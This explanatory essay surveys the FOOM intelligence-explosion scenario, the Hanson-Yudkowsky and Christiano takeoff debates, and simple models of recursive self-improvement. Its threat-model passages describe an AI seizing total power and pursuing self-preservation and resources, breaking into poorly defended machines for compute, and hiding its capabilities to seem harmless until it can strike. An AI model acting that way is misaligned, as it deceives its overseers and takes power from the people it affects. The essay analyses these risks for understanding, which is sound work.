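# The FOOM scenario: one AI gaining total power by accident, with no time for norms of coexistence

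## What does the FOOM scenario claim?

The FOOM scenario is a hypothesis about how one artificial intelligence could come to dominate the world. In it, an AI learns to improve its own design, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Within weeks or less, it goes from roughly human ability to a level far above everyone and everything else. Nobody plans this outcome or has time to respond to it. The AI then pursues whatever goal it happens to have, and people survive only if that goal allows it.

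The name "FOOM" spread through an online debate in late 2008 between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, whose posts fill most of a later book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The mathematician I. J. Good had published the underlying argument decades earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. In this passage he gave no timetable and no reason to expect only one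 such machine.

### The scenario step by step

In Yudkowsky's version, the first stage can last for years. A project builds an AI and improves it through ordinary human work. The AI may already modify its own code, but only weakly. Similarly, a compiler (a program that translates and speeds up other programs) can rewrite itself once and become perhaps 50 percent faster, but it can't improve itself any further.

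Once an AI can do AI research about as well as its makers, it can improve itself. Suppose they ask it for a better method of storing and retrieving memories. For a human programmer this is an ordinary engineering problem, but the AI uses such a method itself, so it can install the result. The improved AI then takes up the next problem. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If the loop is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion.

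The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the process as a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary that Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but past a point that Bostrom called crossover, most of it comes from the AI itself. If effort then rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays at a constant R, the equation becomes dI/dt = cI/R, where c is a constant. Its solution is exponential growth, as with compound interest. Falling recalcitrance makes growth faster than exponential, and steeply rising recalcitrance makes it fizzle out. Yudkowsky expected either an explosion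 or a fizzle, because he thought gradual growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

Crossover is a demanding condition, as Grace illustrated with Google. If the company makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its work time. Feedback that weak takes a very long time to build up. Grace did not think Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff held. She thought its most controversial step was the inference from heavy investment in human-level AI to explosive growth or an early crossover.

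In the scenario, crossover comes early and the AI passes all its rivals. Besides improving its design, it can gain computing power by renting machines or breaking into poorly defended ones. Hanson estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, measured roughly as economic output, to go from unimportant to stronger than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky estimated two to six orders of magnitude of growth from the critical point to molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), with further growth after that.

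The last step concerns the AI's goal. In Yudkowsky's default case, researchers build an AI they understand poorly. Its values drift as it improves itself haphazardly, until it can guarantee that further changes will preserve them. From then on they stay fixed. In one of his examples, an AI learns to value happiness from pictures of smiling people and ends up filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

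### How fast is sudden?

On December 1, 2008, Yudkowsky defined FOOM as a fast, local increase in capability, taking "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting AI would be much smarter than anything else around, and could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop. Ten days later, he wrote that his argument would still hold if FOOM took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping it secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard-of.

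Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Yudkowsky's "weeks" fall between Bostrom's fast and moderate bands. In the narrow sense, FOOM, or sudden takeoff, means a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within weeks or less, inside one project. The word should not also cover a two-year rise, which may be just as dangerous but gives other people a chance to notice and act.

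The scenario still has defenders. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI, closer to the human brain than today's language models. He estimates that getting from the first impressive versions to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and that the AI would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in two years or less, possibly in almost no time. He thinks recursive self-improvement would only shorten a takeoff that is already sharp, because this kind of AI would be easy to improve from the start. Showing that recursive self-improvement is weak would therefore not rule out a sudden takeoff. Byrnes's argument would still depend on whether such an AI is possible, which he infers mainly from the human brain.

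### Goals and power

An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions that best achieve a goal. For example, a chess program compares thousands of moves and plays the most promising one. An optimizer need not feel or want anything. Yudkowsky described natural selection in the same terms, though it has no mind.

Two ideas connect powerful optimizers with danger. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom also argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar instrumental goals, meaning goals that serve as means to something else. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who set out to test this second idea with decision theory, lists self-preservation, preservation of one's desires, self-improvement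 and the acquisition of resources. For example, an AI that calculates digits of pi could use more computers, and it has to stay switched on to keep calculating. An ambition to rule could therefore follow from an ordinary goal and enough ability, without anyone programming it.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition. The holder may choose not to use it. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage in the first years of the atomic bomb and chose not to use it. Another doubted that a few bombs would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had survived the German invasion.

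A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top and no rival able to check it. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote that it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It may or may not be tyrannical, and it can arise gradually or suddenly. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that spreads because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders.

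### Five assumptions

The FOOM scenario joins five assumptions, each of which can be false while the others are true.

- Speed: the takeoff lasts weeks or less, too short for governments, rival projects or the public to react. Because faster AI research is what would drive most versions of a rapid takeoff, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat the degree to which AI accelerates that research as the leading indicator to watch.
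- Locality: the gains of the takeoff stay inside one project and do not spread through the economy. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts takeoff scenarios by their assumptions, describes how they might spread instead. The leading project could sell its algorithms or rent out its AI, or its secrets could leak to rivals.
- Accident: neither the makers nor anyone else meant the AI to take power.
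- A single agent: the AI that wins is one optimizer with one goal. This differs from locality, since one company could hold the whole lead and still run a million copies of its AI. *Paths to singleton* treats agents with identical goals as one agent, on the ground that they would coordinate well. Copies whose goals had drifted apart would be rivals inside the same company.
- No restraint: the AI has no value or rule that keeps it from harming or dispossessing others once it can.

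| Assumption dropped | Conclusion that falls | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | People have no time to respond | A slow takeoff still ends in one ruler |
| Locality | One project outruns everyone | A fast takeoff produces several powerful AIs |
| Accident | Nobody chose the outcome | A person, company or state uses AI to seize power |
| A single agent | One goal decides the future | Many AIs in the leading project bargain or fight |
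| No restraint | Total power ruins everyone else | A singleton leaves people alive and free |

A slow rise to sole power is a real possibility. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not in the long run, partly because human organization has grown from bands to city-states to nation states and international bodies. *Paths to singleton* adds an economic route. If investment in intelligence keeps paying better than every other investment, and its returns keep increasing, a small lead can become insurmountable without any sudden jump.

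Yudkowsky concluded that humans would be in trouble even if many AIs traded improvements with one another, because biological brains cannot install the upgrades. He wrote that humans in such an economy would resemble a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology.

Dropping the assumption that the AI lacks restraint changes the scenario the most. One participant in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion objected that the scenario presupposes egoistic AIs. Another replied that a singleton's goals could be entirely about the welfare of others, and that it might use its power only to prevent things like murder. Yudkowsky made a related point when he asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Someone with that much power doesn't need to crush enemies, so they can't excuse cruelty as necessary. But this doesn't protect people from an optimizer that is indifferent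 to them and has a use for the land they live on.

### The claim that ethics has no time to form

The scenario leaves out restraint partly because of a view about where restraint comes from. Coexistence norms are rules or values that lead agents with different goals to leave one another alive, free and in possession of their property. Repeated interaction means dealings between the same parties that each expects to continue, so that conduct now affects treatment later. The claim can then be put exactly:

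1. Coexistence norms arise from repeated interaction between parties who need each other.
2. A sudden takeoff is too short for such interaction between the AI and anyone else.
3. Afterwards the AI needs nobody, so such interaction never begins.
4. The AI therefore holds total power without coexistence norms.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the AI keeps no norms from before the takeoff. Yudkowsky's default case fits this assumption, because the AI's makers instill values badly and self-modification then changes them.

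*Paths to singleton* gives the reasoning behind the first and third steps. Strong parties today mostly trade with weak ones instead of robbing them, because conquest takes a lot of resources and because the most valuable resource is often the other people, who lose most of their value when enslaved. An AI far stronger than each of its rivals would have neither reason to trade, since it could conquer them easily, copy itself onto their hardware and use it as well as they did. Yudkowsky had mentioned this possibility in passing in 2008, when he wrote that a self-improving AI would not be "bound to cooperation" with large societies of equals whose goals differ from its own.

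The shortage of time and the absence of equals are separate problems. An AI that took fifty years to reach sole power would have had plenty of time to deal with others, but would still need nobody at the end. Whether a period is too short also depends on how fast the parties think and act. Yudkowsky estimates that a week contains about 10^15 successive operations for processors running at two billion cycles a second. Two AIs could deal with each other a great many times in that week, while a human committee might meet once. The second step is therefore most plausible for dealings between an AI and people.

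Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would force decisions about new norms and laws, including the rights of digital beings, much faster than human institutions are designed to work. This warning is about the rules people make for AI, while the claim above is about the values an AI acquires, and either could fail without the other.

There are several ways to deny the claim:

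- Norms may have another source. Designers could build them in, or an AI could learn them from human writing and training before any takeoff. Yudkowsky's own hope was of this kind: a superintelligence that helps people "because that is its nature", with no need of anything in return.
- The takeoff may last years, long enough for people and AIs to deal with each other repeatedly.
- Several AIs may emerge together and need rules among themselves. In a 2007 talk that a participant in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion transcribed, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a constitution for a large community of AIs and humans, in which AIs would monitor other AIs because people would be too slow.
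- A lone power may still have reasons for restraint, for instance if it cannot be sure that it is alone. By Bostrom's definition, even a government of the whole Earth is no singleton while independent space colonies or an alien civilization lie within reach.

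## Why did some researchers expect one AI to outrun the whole world?

When Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate in November 2008, both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few inventions had ever mattered as much. They disagreed most about locality. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent.

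Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on speed. Hanson had studied the few times the world economy's growth rate jumped. He projected that the next jump would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double in a week to a month. He expected the whole economy to take part in that growth, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull far ahead of the rest of the economy.

### The UberTool thought experiment

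Hanson began by imagining a company whose tools could help people improve its other tools. Better computers, for example, can lead to better design software, which leads to better computers. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve quickly. Such bursts usually run out soon, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

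Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds a promising set of such tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own tool developers more productive, round after round. It emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

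The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and he then led a skilled team that tried it for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But as Hanson wrote in *Friendly Teams*, the group came nowhere near displacing anyone. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and a large community of builders and users has to accumulate them. He saw no reason why a small AI project would be an exception.

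Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He objected to comparing a computer mouse with a bigger prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, heavily involved in planning. He focused on how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its own next improvement. He thought this speed explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

### Yudkowsky's reasons

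Yudkowsky's favorite evidence was the human brain. By his figures, humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans build cities. He wrote a dialogue in which two observers who have never seen intelligence argue about the first humans. One is a skeptic who finds hand axes unimpressive compared with a living cell that can divide, and who reasons that if humans turn out to be good at trading ideas, chimpanzees will be 95 percent as good. The skeptic's reasoning sounds sensible at each step but leads to a badly wrong forecast.

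Yudkowsky guessed that our ancestors' minds improved in a cascade, with each improvement making the next one easier to reach. The ability to model other individuals might have helped them model themselves, then helped language develop, and then made cleverness more useful in group politics. Natural selection did not have to speed up for this to happen. If the design of minds contains thresholds like this, the first AI to cross one could leave nearly identical rivals far behind.

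He also thought that a few insights about architecture, the basic design of a mind, mattered most. He used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. In a live rematch with Hanson in 2011, he guessed that getting from existing AI to superhuman AI would take about ten insights, and possibly only one or two important ones. On this view, a small team could win because it knew something that everyone else had missed.

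The third reason was self-modification. The products of evolution, such as cats, rarely change how evolution works. When one did, as with sexual reproduction, Yudkowsky thought later changes came faster. Humans invented writing and science with brains that have stayed much the same since before farming. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be changing the thing that does the inventing. Yudkowsky therefore distrusted forecasts that assumed past growth rates would continue once AI could do this. Moore's law, for example, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, depended on engineers who think at human speed.

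Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay with one AI because they would be hard to share. AI programs in 2008 had incompatible designs, and researchers seldom reused what one program had learned in another. He argued that even two AIs running the same code would have trouble. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concepts about it, and their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He also thought an AI would find it much easier to change its own code than to sell the change to an AI with a different design. By the time AIs could understand and install one another's improvements, they could do AI research themselves, and the takeoff would already have started.

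### Hanson's reasons

Hanson answered the example of the chimpanzees by noting that useful genes can hardly cross from one species to another, so a better brain could spread only if the animals that had it multiplied. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far innovators can pull ahead. He thought the question was what would stop an AI's discoveries from spreading the same way.

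Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in an industry outdoes the rest. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when past wins make future wins easier. It shrinks when competitors can copy one another, use common standards or need one another's products. Life on Earth is an extreme case, since our form of life seems to have wiped out every other. Farming and industry produced much smaller gaps, which he thought was mainly because information spread more easily.

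He also expected innovation to consist mostly of small pieces. A few insights help with a huge range of problems, but many more help with only a narrow range. He thought an AI's abilities would come largely from its content, the vast knowledge it had collected, much as people today are powerful because of what earlier generations learned. No single project could easily rediscover all that knowledge.

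Trade was another reason to expect the gains to spread, because suppliers share in the success of a firm that depends on them. Hanson noted that large firms that try to do everything internally are usually less efficient than smaller ones that buy from each other. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, doubted that this would hold for the first group to emulate human brains cheaply on computers. Such a group would earn far more from its research money than anyone else could, as long as nobody else knew the design, and selling the technology would end that advantage. Yudkowsky added that many information companies already keep their source code private and sell services instead. The leading AI companies now do much the same with their best models, though this has not stopped rivals from catching up.

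Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they used different methods. Hanson relied on ideas that economists had tested on many cases of growth, and he thought Yudkowsky was relying on an untested theory of his own. That theory seemed to imply that the arrival of human culture was a far bigger break than the arrival of farming or industry, but Hanson found that growth changed by similar amounts each time. He had only a handful of transitions to work with, which could make his forecast reasonable but couldn't rule out Yudkowsky's. Hanson himself put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between one in four and one in two.

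### Christiano's alternative

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. Unlike Hanson, he didn't expect emulated brains to come first. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the argument that followed, Scott Alexander quotes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year.

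Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of a powerful technology usually comes first and is usually still valuable. He therefore expected someone to build an AI that could transform the world over several years before anyone built one that could do it overnight. People would then see that a huge change was under way, and they could test weaker systems before the strongest ones arrived. In a sudden takeoff, they would need to have any safety method ready in advance, without having tried it on a similar system.

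Past jumps in economic growth give this expectation some support. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this test, the Industrial Revolution would count as slow. However, estimates of ancient output are very rough, and none of these changes involved machines that could do research.

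Christiano also had to explain the large jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans. He argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a small change could produce a large gain. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for useful abilities and should find such gains early. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales jump overnight when it opens one, but few real companies would leave so obvious a gap.

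Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that a fairly small change in design can open up many fields at once. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear plants. Christiano's answer gives a reason to think such a leap is less likely when people are searching for useful abilities, but it doesn't show that they will find every intermediate step.

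### Can a smooth curve hide a break?

In 2021 Yudkowsky replied to Christiano at length, and the two then argued directly. Yudkowsky's main point was that progress can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction dies out if each split causes 0.999 further splits on average, but it keeps growing if that average rises slightly to 1.001.

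The same problem affects measurements of AI. Perplexity, a standard score for language models, measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On one well-known test, OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the existing trend in this score. The pseudonymous commenter Gwern objected that no one had been able to tell from the score which abilities GPT-3, released in 2020, would have. A forecaster could predict a future model's score fairly well and still not know when a model would be able to design weapons.

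Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the warning signs might also be missing from economic data. First, regulators can keep a useful AI off the market, but they can't delay a catastrophe, which doesn't require their approval. He said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. Second, a capable AI might hide what it can do. In Alexander's illustration, an AI with an IQ of 200 needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its IQ doubles every six months, so its best plan is to seem harmless for a year.

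Christiano was willing to make gradual predictions about any measure Yudkowsky named, such as the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does. He also argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI must come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the interval might be a month or even an hour. Alexander sided with Christiano. He saw no reason why an AI could not do two thirds of research work, as interns do in some laboratories, before it could do all of it. He thought a long stretch without useful gains, followed by superintelligence, was a specific prediction that needed its own evidence.

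The two men struggled to find a prediction on which they differed, because both expected growth to look steady until late in AI's development. They eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky thinking an early win a little more likely than Christiano did. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That slightly favors Yudkowsky's view, but success in a mathematics contest is weak evidence of whether one project can outrun the world. When Alexander wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff a 69 percent chance, about 4 points lower than before the debate.

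### How have the predictions aged?

Neither side of the 2008 debate foresaw the route AI would take. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that the feasible approaches were coding an AI directly or emulating scanned human brains. Hanson expected emulation to succeed first, which now looks wrong. The successful systems are neural networks. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside them until they perform well, and programmers don't write in their knowledge by hand.

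Hanson also saw promise in Cyc, a long-running project whose staff entered facts about the world one by one as logical statements. Yudkowsky dismissed it because a program can store a sentence about engineers without knowing what an engineer is. He was clearly right, and learned systems have overtaken Cyc at almost everything. But he had in mind an AI built by people with deep insight into intelligence, whereas developers of neural networks understand rather little of what their systems have learned.

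Hanson's view of computing power held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the day, perhaps even on one from 1996. Hanson thought that AI mostly advanced when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet started the boom in deep learning, largely because its makers used graphics chips to train a much bigger network than before. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that researchers in 2008 could have done a great deal with today's algorithms, and that algorithms have lately improved faster than hardware. Yudkowsky himself blames the huge computing bills on the limits of the researchers. He may be right about what is possible in principle,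 but his view would not have led a reader in 2008 to expect the growth in computing power over the following decade.

The evidence on sharing is mixed but favors Hanson. He predicted that AI designs would converge, as designs for cars and other machines had, and that this would make improvements easier to share. Most leading models now use variants of one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A better way to train transformers can help with text, images and speech alike, and rival companies adopt it quickly. It is harder to transfer what a model has learned. Developers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers, but usually only if both started from the same partly trained network. They can also train one model on another's answers, a method hobbyists used to pass on some of GPT-4's abilities to smaller models. Still, companies train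 most new models largely from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But because design ideas do spread, his strongest reason for locality is now much weaker. Today, a leader is more likely to stay ahead through secrecy or access to chips.

Yudkowsky was right to doubt that the world would fill up with specialized AIs that each matched people in a single field. He argued that an AI able to do biology research would need a mind that could also learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can make other things too. General-purpose language models are closer to this than to a collection of specialists. In September 2021 he wrote that deep learning had scaled up and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture he had argued to Hanson, which he took as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his own position. But broad ability arrived in systems that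 could not yet redesign themselves, which left years for people to study, sell and copy them. This counts against his expectation that one AI would outrun the world.

Whether AI needs human knowledge is less settled. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky counted this as strong evidence against Hanson, because centuries of human expertise had turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools that learn quickly. Go has fixed rules, and a program can produce a huge number of practice games by playing against itself. Language models, the most general systems so far, depend on an enormous amount of human writing, which favors Hanson. Later systems may not keep needing people, though, since a model that has learned from human text may then learn a great deal from its own practice.

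The two sides can't agree on how to score the dispute about insights, and neither debater said in advance how to tell a big insight from a small one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as the result of hundreds of small improvements over GPT-3, which sounds like Hanson's view. Others credit one simple idea, the transformer, plus a lot of computing power and engineering.

Christiano has been right about early commercial use. General-purpose AI became a mass product and attracted vast investment well before superintelligence, and regulators did not keep it off the market. But his actual test is still unresolved, because world output has not yet doubled within any four-year period.

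Yudkowsky named some outcomes that would count against his theory. In one, programmers bring an AI to the level of a very smart person and then beyond, with little help from the AI itself, and it keeps improving smoothly without ever setting off an intelligence explosion. Language models have followed the first part of this path. AI now does a growing share of the work on its successors, so what happens next will test his theory better than anything so far.

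### Continuous does not mean slow

Christiano mainly argues that AI progress will be continuous, meaning it will have no large jumps. Continuous progress can still be fast, though people easily mistake his position for a prediction of decades of calm. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay critical of his reply about chimpanzees, points out that even his continuous takeoff would be much faster than any mainstream view allows.

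Simple arithmetic shows how the two ideas differ. In the discussion under *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considered a world where AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 while AI output triples every year.

| Time | Human output | AI output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years before AI matches humans | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
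| AI matches humans | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One year later | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The economy roughly doubles over the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this world is almost exactly on the boundary of Christiano's test. If AI output instead grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI had added only about 12 percent to the economy. Total output would go from 1.125 to 2.25 in twelve months. By Christiano's test that is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a steady rate throughout.

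Christiano thought real growth would be more gradual than this, because people and AIs produce more together than they would separately. Even so, he raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Nearly all of that probability was on cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he gave less than 10 percent to the kind of abrupt leap Yudkowsky had in mind. A takeoff can therefore count as fast by Christiano's test and still last far longer than the weeks or hours of FOOM.

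The researcher Tom Davidson expected AI to advance quickly even without sudden jumps. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he thought AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where the height changes little from one millimeter to the next but the slope is still dangerously steep.

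## Can AI research speed itself up until progress becomes sudden?

Whether gradual AI progress can become sudden depends largely on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI works on improving AI, and the improved version can then do more of that work, though how much more is an open question.

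Yudkowsky sketched three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more computing power, and a million artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AI takes over research bit by bit and the world economy's growth rate climbs gradually, roughly as Hanson expected. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves itself very quickly, without having to wait for new chip factories.

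Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion was the more likely outcome, partly because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Better brains had apparently not become exponentially harder to find. He admitted that this point was very simplified, and it is weak evidence of how hard it is to improve software.

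His account of the first nuclear reactor is more useful here because it shows that the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much each round adds. The same is true of AI research. In Chicago in 1942, each neutron in Enrico Fermi's pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the pile's output doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out immediately, the same multiplication would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

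### A simple model of the loop

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by its efficiency. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let R be all the research effort so far. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Then two equations describe the loop, where c is a constant:

S = R^r

rate of change in R = c × S

The returns parameter r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define it the same way in their 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

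For software to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

At r = 2, for example, each doubling takes 41 percent more work than the previous one, but the workforce has grown by 100 percent. The time per doubling shrinks by a factor of about 0.71. At r = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the pace stays the same. At r = 0.5, the work quadruples while the workforce only doubles. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are very different:

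| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time until software is about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 3 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 500 years |

At r = 2, the tenth doubling takes eight days, and infinitely many doublings occur between months 20 and 21. Any r above 1 gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, while any r below 1 makes each doubling take longer than the last.

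Six months is a plausible starting point for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, while people still did most of the research.

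The model includes the number of researchers but not how clever each one is, so a thousandfold gain in S means a thousand times as many AI researchers, not one researcher of vastly superhuman ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter. That paper uses r for a different exponent, which equals 1.5 when r in the model above is 2. In both versions, growth reaches infinity in finite time only when r is above 1.

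### Why a real process stops short of infinity

Curves like the one for r = 2 have misled people before. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

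The equations also treat improvement as continuous, whereas real AI research goes in rounds. Someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time. If a round can never take less than, say, a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the year's total is finite, however large the gains are. Improvement could become infinite in a limited time only if the rounds shrank towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit.

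Some parts of AI development can be improved much faster than others. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades to design. A better way to train a model takes months to develop, while a change to the software that lets a model use tools can take seconds. The quick improvements cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out soon if nothing else improved.

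According to the paper, an explosion would therefore go through several phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a steady but much faster exponential. Finally, it levels off at a ceiling, which might come from the hardware, the training data or the type of algorithm, and might be well below the limits of intelligence itself.

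A takeoff could still be fast. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### How large is r?

Eth and Davidson concluded that the loop could plausibly overcome diminishing returns even if the number of chips stayed the same. In a 2025 companion paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months, the highest value gives an explosion in about 15 months. At the lowest value, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last.

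The range is wide because nobody has watched AI do all of its own research, so researchers have to infer r from the history of software that people wrote. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe earlier estimates of this kind as imperfect and mixed across fields. They break r into two parts: how much research suffers when many people work at once and duplicate each other's efforts, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

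Even a reliable figure for r today would not be enough to predict whether an explosion will happen, because r can change. Software might improve easily for five doublings and then get stuck, or the reverse. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that returns measured over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. They are still some evidence, as is whether they are rising or falling.

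### Experiments need computing power

AIs that do research need chips both to think and to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed, a company could end up with millions of AI researchers waiting to run experiments on the same chips.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for instance by designing their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits progress. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

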